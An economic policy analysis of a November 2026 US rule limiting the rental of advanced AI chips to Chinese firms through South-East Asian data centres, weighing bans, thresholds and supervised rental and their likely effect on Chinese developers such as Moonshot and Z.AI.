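Investigating customers also costs little under the licence rule of November 2026. An operator that rents out 800 H100s at $2 an hour each earns about $14 million a year and can afford to trace the owners of every large tenant. Losing those tenants, or waiting for permission to buy more chips, would cost it much more.

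American companies are exempt from the location-based licence in the five named countries, but their Asian competitors must wait for one. If a Malaysian cloud company wants 1,000 B300s, Nvidia's top chip, each month of waiting could postpone about $5.2 million in revenue, based on the rental price of $7.19 an hour reported by Stan (2026) in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*. The licence may delay the chips by less than the full wait, since new B300 orders already take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive and the company can apply during that time.

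The risk of a refusal is harder to manage. A bank that lends for a data centre wants assurance that the chips will arrive, and an American borrower can give it more. In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, the economist Garcia Herrero (2026) counts $48 billion of syndicated loans (loans shared among several banks) for data centres in South-East Asia since 2023. Banks from the region provided 31% of this lending, European banks 19% and Chinese banks 12%. Mustaffa reports that investors and lenders are already reassessing the risks in Malaysia.

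The exemption could also lead some Asian cloud companies to rent out data-centre space instead of chips. About 84% of the region's data-centre capacity is already colocation, in which tenants rent space in the owner's building. If a Chinese tenant leaves, the owner can lease the space to Amazon or Microsoft, which can import their own chips more easily. The owner still collects rent, but the American company gets the more valuable business of renting out the chips.

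American private equity firms own four of the region's ten largest data-centre businesses and are considering selling them, according to Garcia Herrero. A business can use the exemption when it buys chips if its ultimate parent is American. It would probably lose the exemption if a Malaysian conglomerate bought it, so American buyers may be able to offer more for it.

The way the rule counts linked sites favours small independent operators. An American cloud whose Asian sites count as linked may have to fit all its Chinese customers under a single limit of 12 million TPP, while an unconnected operator in Osaka doesn't have to share its limit with other sites. The Osaka company might therefore be more willing than Amazon to serve a Shanghai game studio that wants 300 H100s.

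### Reactions from the industry and the five countries

Asian providers are trying to sell American buyers the capacity they had planned to rent to Tencent and other Chinese companies, according to Ronit Jain, the chief executive of Liquid Compute. The price of renting a B300 fell 7% between the end of October and late November, from $7.72 an hour to $7.19, according to his company's index. Jain expects it to keep falling. He didn't name any buyers or sellers, and he gains from publicity about spare chips because he is building an exchange for computing capacity.

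The price was still 58% higher than a year earlier, and the long waits for new chips suggest that demand remains strong. Other customers can probably rent much of the capacity that Chinese tenants give up, though prices from the first week of the rule are weak evidence.

Chip makers benefit from rental because cloud companies, such as those in Malaysia, must buy chips to serve Chinese customers. Before the rule, Nvidia defended both ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia and Megaspeed's service to Alibaba as lawful. But while demand for Nvidia's chips exceeds supply, other customers would buy any chips that these cloud companies didn't. The rule affects chip factories such as TSMC and Samsung differently because it also makes it harder for them to accept some designs from Chinese companies.

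Singapore called itself a "trusted international business hub" in a statement on 16 November and said it didn't condone companies using their links with the country to evade other countries' laws. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, reported that Singapore was also discussing the details with American officials. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, warned that the crackdown could end the region's data-centre boom.

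Malaysia has told 117 approved data-centre projects to comply, according to a Financial Times report that Stan cites. Malaysia has more to lose than most countries, since Garcia Herrero estimates that over 45% of capacity in both Malaysia and Thailand has links to China. For Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia together, her estimate is 32% based on known owners and tenants, and 63% if every unknown tenant is Chinese. The range is wide because people outside these companies know little about their customers.

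Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil appear to have said less in public. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) treats Indonesia and Thailand as facing the same restrictions as their neighbours. Southeast Asian governments have good reason to avoid taking sides, because both American and Chinese technology companies have promised to invest billions of dollars in the region (Wen, *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test*, 2026).

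### The case for supervised rental

The argument for letting Chinese companies rent chips under supervision is that a provider can measure their use and cut them off, American companies earn money from the rentals, and Chinese developers keep using American technology.

A provider can easily measure a tenant's usage and cut it off, technically speaking, but it has to be willing to do so. Aolani would be reluctant to disconnect ByteDance over a suspicion because it would depend heavily on ByteDance's business. A large American cloud provider relies less on any one customer, but it has no general duty to identify its customers, so it may not be supervising the rental that the November rule still allows inside the United States.

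Renting AI chips to Chinese companies brings in a lot of revenue, but much of it goes to companies outside the United States. At the market rental price of a B300, 36,000 chips would bring in about $2.3 billion a year, and in ByteDance's case a Malaysian provider would collect it. American companies would earn their share mainly by selling the hardware. Because buyers already wait half a year or more for chips, American companies would lose little if that provider stopped buying. Lost revenue would be a much stronger argument against restrictions if chip prices collapsed and Nvidia had unsold stock.

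The argument about technology depends on what Chinese developers would use instead. Garcia Herrero puts the performance of two leading Chinese chips, Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590, at about 55% to 75% below that of an H100. ByteDance's planned cluster is equal to about 91,000 H100s, so replacing it would take:

91,000 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 202,000 chips at best

91,000 ÷ 0.25 = 364,000 chips at worst

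This assumes that the Chinese chips work together as well as Nvidia's. Developers would also have to compete with phone and car companies for the limited capacity of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. So developers can't quickly switch to domestic chips, though a ban on rental would guarantee Huawei plenty of customers while it improves its products.

Beijing already wants to rely less on American chips and would probably support Huawei whether or not Washington restricted chip rental. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that controls can delay China's progress but can't secure a lasting American lead. He recommends combining targeted restrictions with investment in American innovation. Blocking China's access to rented chips could fit that advice if it delayed China at an important time.

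### The case for closing rental

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, supported the November rule, arguing that America's best AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

A customer that loses access to the chips keeps the model it has trained. The Chinese developer Z.AI is working on a model with about 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes each, they take up 6 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 80 minutes. Developers also save copies throughout a training run in case the hardware fails. If a provider cuts off a customer when the run is 90% complete, the customer can finish it elsewhere with a tenth of the computation the full run requires. Supervision therefore has to block a run before it starts or stop it soon afterwards.

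The argument is weaker for inference, because a company that rents chips only to run a finished model has to stop serving its users when the provider cuts it off. This would favour banning rental for training and allowing it under supervision for inference. Providers would then have to tell the two apart, which they can't yet do reliably when a customer hides what it is using the chips for.

The other argument is that rental makes up for the chips Chinese companies can't buy. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that has argued for tighter chip controls, estimates that computing power rented abroad accounts for 23% of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32% in 2027. Garcia Herrero, who cites these figures, adds that about two thirds of the overseas demand is in South-East Asia, or about 15% of China's total. These numbers could be very inaccurate because rental contracts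 are private.

Prices give some independent evidence that a ban on renting chips abroad could push some Chinese developers towards smuggling. A server with B300 chips costs up to $3.4 million on the grey market in Shenzhen, Stan reports. Such a server normally holds eight chips, and renting eight would cost $57.52 an hour at the November price. The same money would pay for nearly seven years of legal rental. Chinese developers therefore had good reason to rent abroad rather than buy smuggled servers, and a ban removes that cheaper option. American officials would find smuggled servers in Shenzhen even harder to monitor than rented ones in Malaysia.

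Chinese companies may also be able to buy H200s, since the Bureau of Industry and Security now considers applications to export them to China case by case. It is odd to restrict rental while considering sales, because a sale is permanent, unlike a rental, which the provider can end. The best defence of this policy is that an H200 has less than half the total processing performance (TPP) of the Blackwell chips that Chinese companies want to rent.

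### Delays at Moonshot and Z.AI

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

That delay is much longer than the national estimate implies. If China lost the 23% of its computing power that it rents abroad, the remaining 77% would take about 1.3 times as long to do the same work, so six months would become just under eight. Moonshot would have to lose about half its computing power for the time between its releases to double, assuming that time depends only on computing power.

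Moonshot may well depend on rental more than the average Chinese company does, but it also has reasons to overstate the harm. It might hope to win relief in talks over the US-China trade truce, which ends on 10 January 2027, or want to prepare investors for a late release. American supporters of the rule would also welcome the figure, though their interests are opposed to Moonshot's.

Z.AI has delayed its 3-trillion-parameter model, GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November. One of The Business Times' sources blamed the delay partly on American companies' defences against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. The source said the new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule took effect on 19 November, so it can't explain much of the delay before then.

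On 23 November Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model perform as well as models three or four times its size. If true, this suggests that better methods can make up for some of the missing chips, but Z.AI has an interest in making the claim.

The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also describes Chinese developers as facing both restrictions at once, which makes the effect of the chip rule hard to measure. If Chinese models fall behind in 2027, the defences against distillation may have contributed as much as the loss of rented chips, though supporters of the rule will credit the rule.

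### How far behind Chinese models could fall

The Business Times reports that, despite years of export controls on chips, Chinese companies have developed competitive models at much lower cost than their American rivals.

Chinese developers kept up while they could still legally rent chips abroad, which is evidence that controls on shipments alone did not hold them back for long. Opponents of controls could use this to argue that closing rental will fail too. Supporters could reply that rental is one of the reasons shipment controls failed. The record so far doesn't show who is right, because rental was legal during this period.

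Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors. Longer intervals between releases could produce a gap of that size on their own. Take, for illustration, a developer whose model is three months behind on the day it comes out. Its model then gets more out of date until the next release, so its average lag is:

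3 + (6 ÷ 2) = 6 months, with a release every six months

3 + (12 ÷ 2) = 9 months, with a release every year

Just before the next release, the lag would be 9 months in the first case and 15 months in the second. The lag for China as a whole would be smaller, because several developers release models at different times and users can switch to the newest.

### Evidence for a ban, a threshold or supervised rental

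A complete ban on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies would make most sense if a few hundred chips were enough to do serious harm, for example by running a model that finds software vulnerabilities for an intelligence agency. It would also make sense if developers could easily split large jobs among many providers. But cloud providers would lose much harmless business with carmakers, game studios and retailers.

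A threshold is better if the main concern is large training runs and splitting them remains slow and expensive. The licence rule should produce some evidence on this. If many data centres supply Chinese customers with just under 758 H100s, or the equivalent, that will suggest customers are dividing their work to avoid the limit, as bank customers did with cash deposits. If hardly any do, the threshold is probably working, or at least few people are trying to get round it this way.

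The case for supervised rental depends on evidence that providers actually cut customers off. The cases known so far are discouraging, though they mostly involve foreign companies with little American oversight. Supervised rental would become more attractive if SMIC greatly increased its output, because a ban would then delay Chinese developers less and help Huawei more. A rise in smuggling after November 2026 would also strengthen the case for it.

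Garcia Herrero suggests watching rental prices, Malaysia's imports of servers, US licence approvals for Chinese tenants and cancelled leases. Moonshot's releases will provide another test. If the company loses its overseas chips and still publishes a major model every six months in 2027, either rental mattered less than it expected or it has found other chips.
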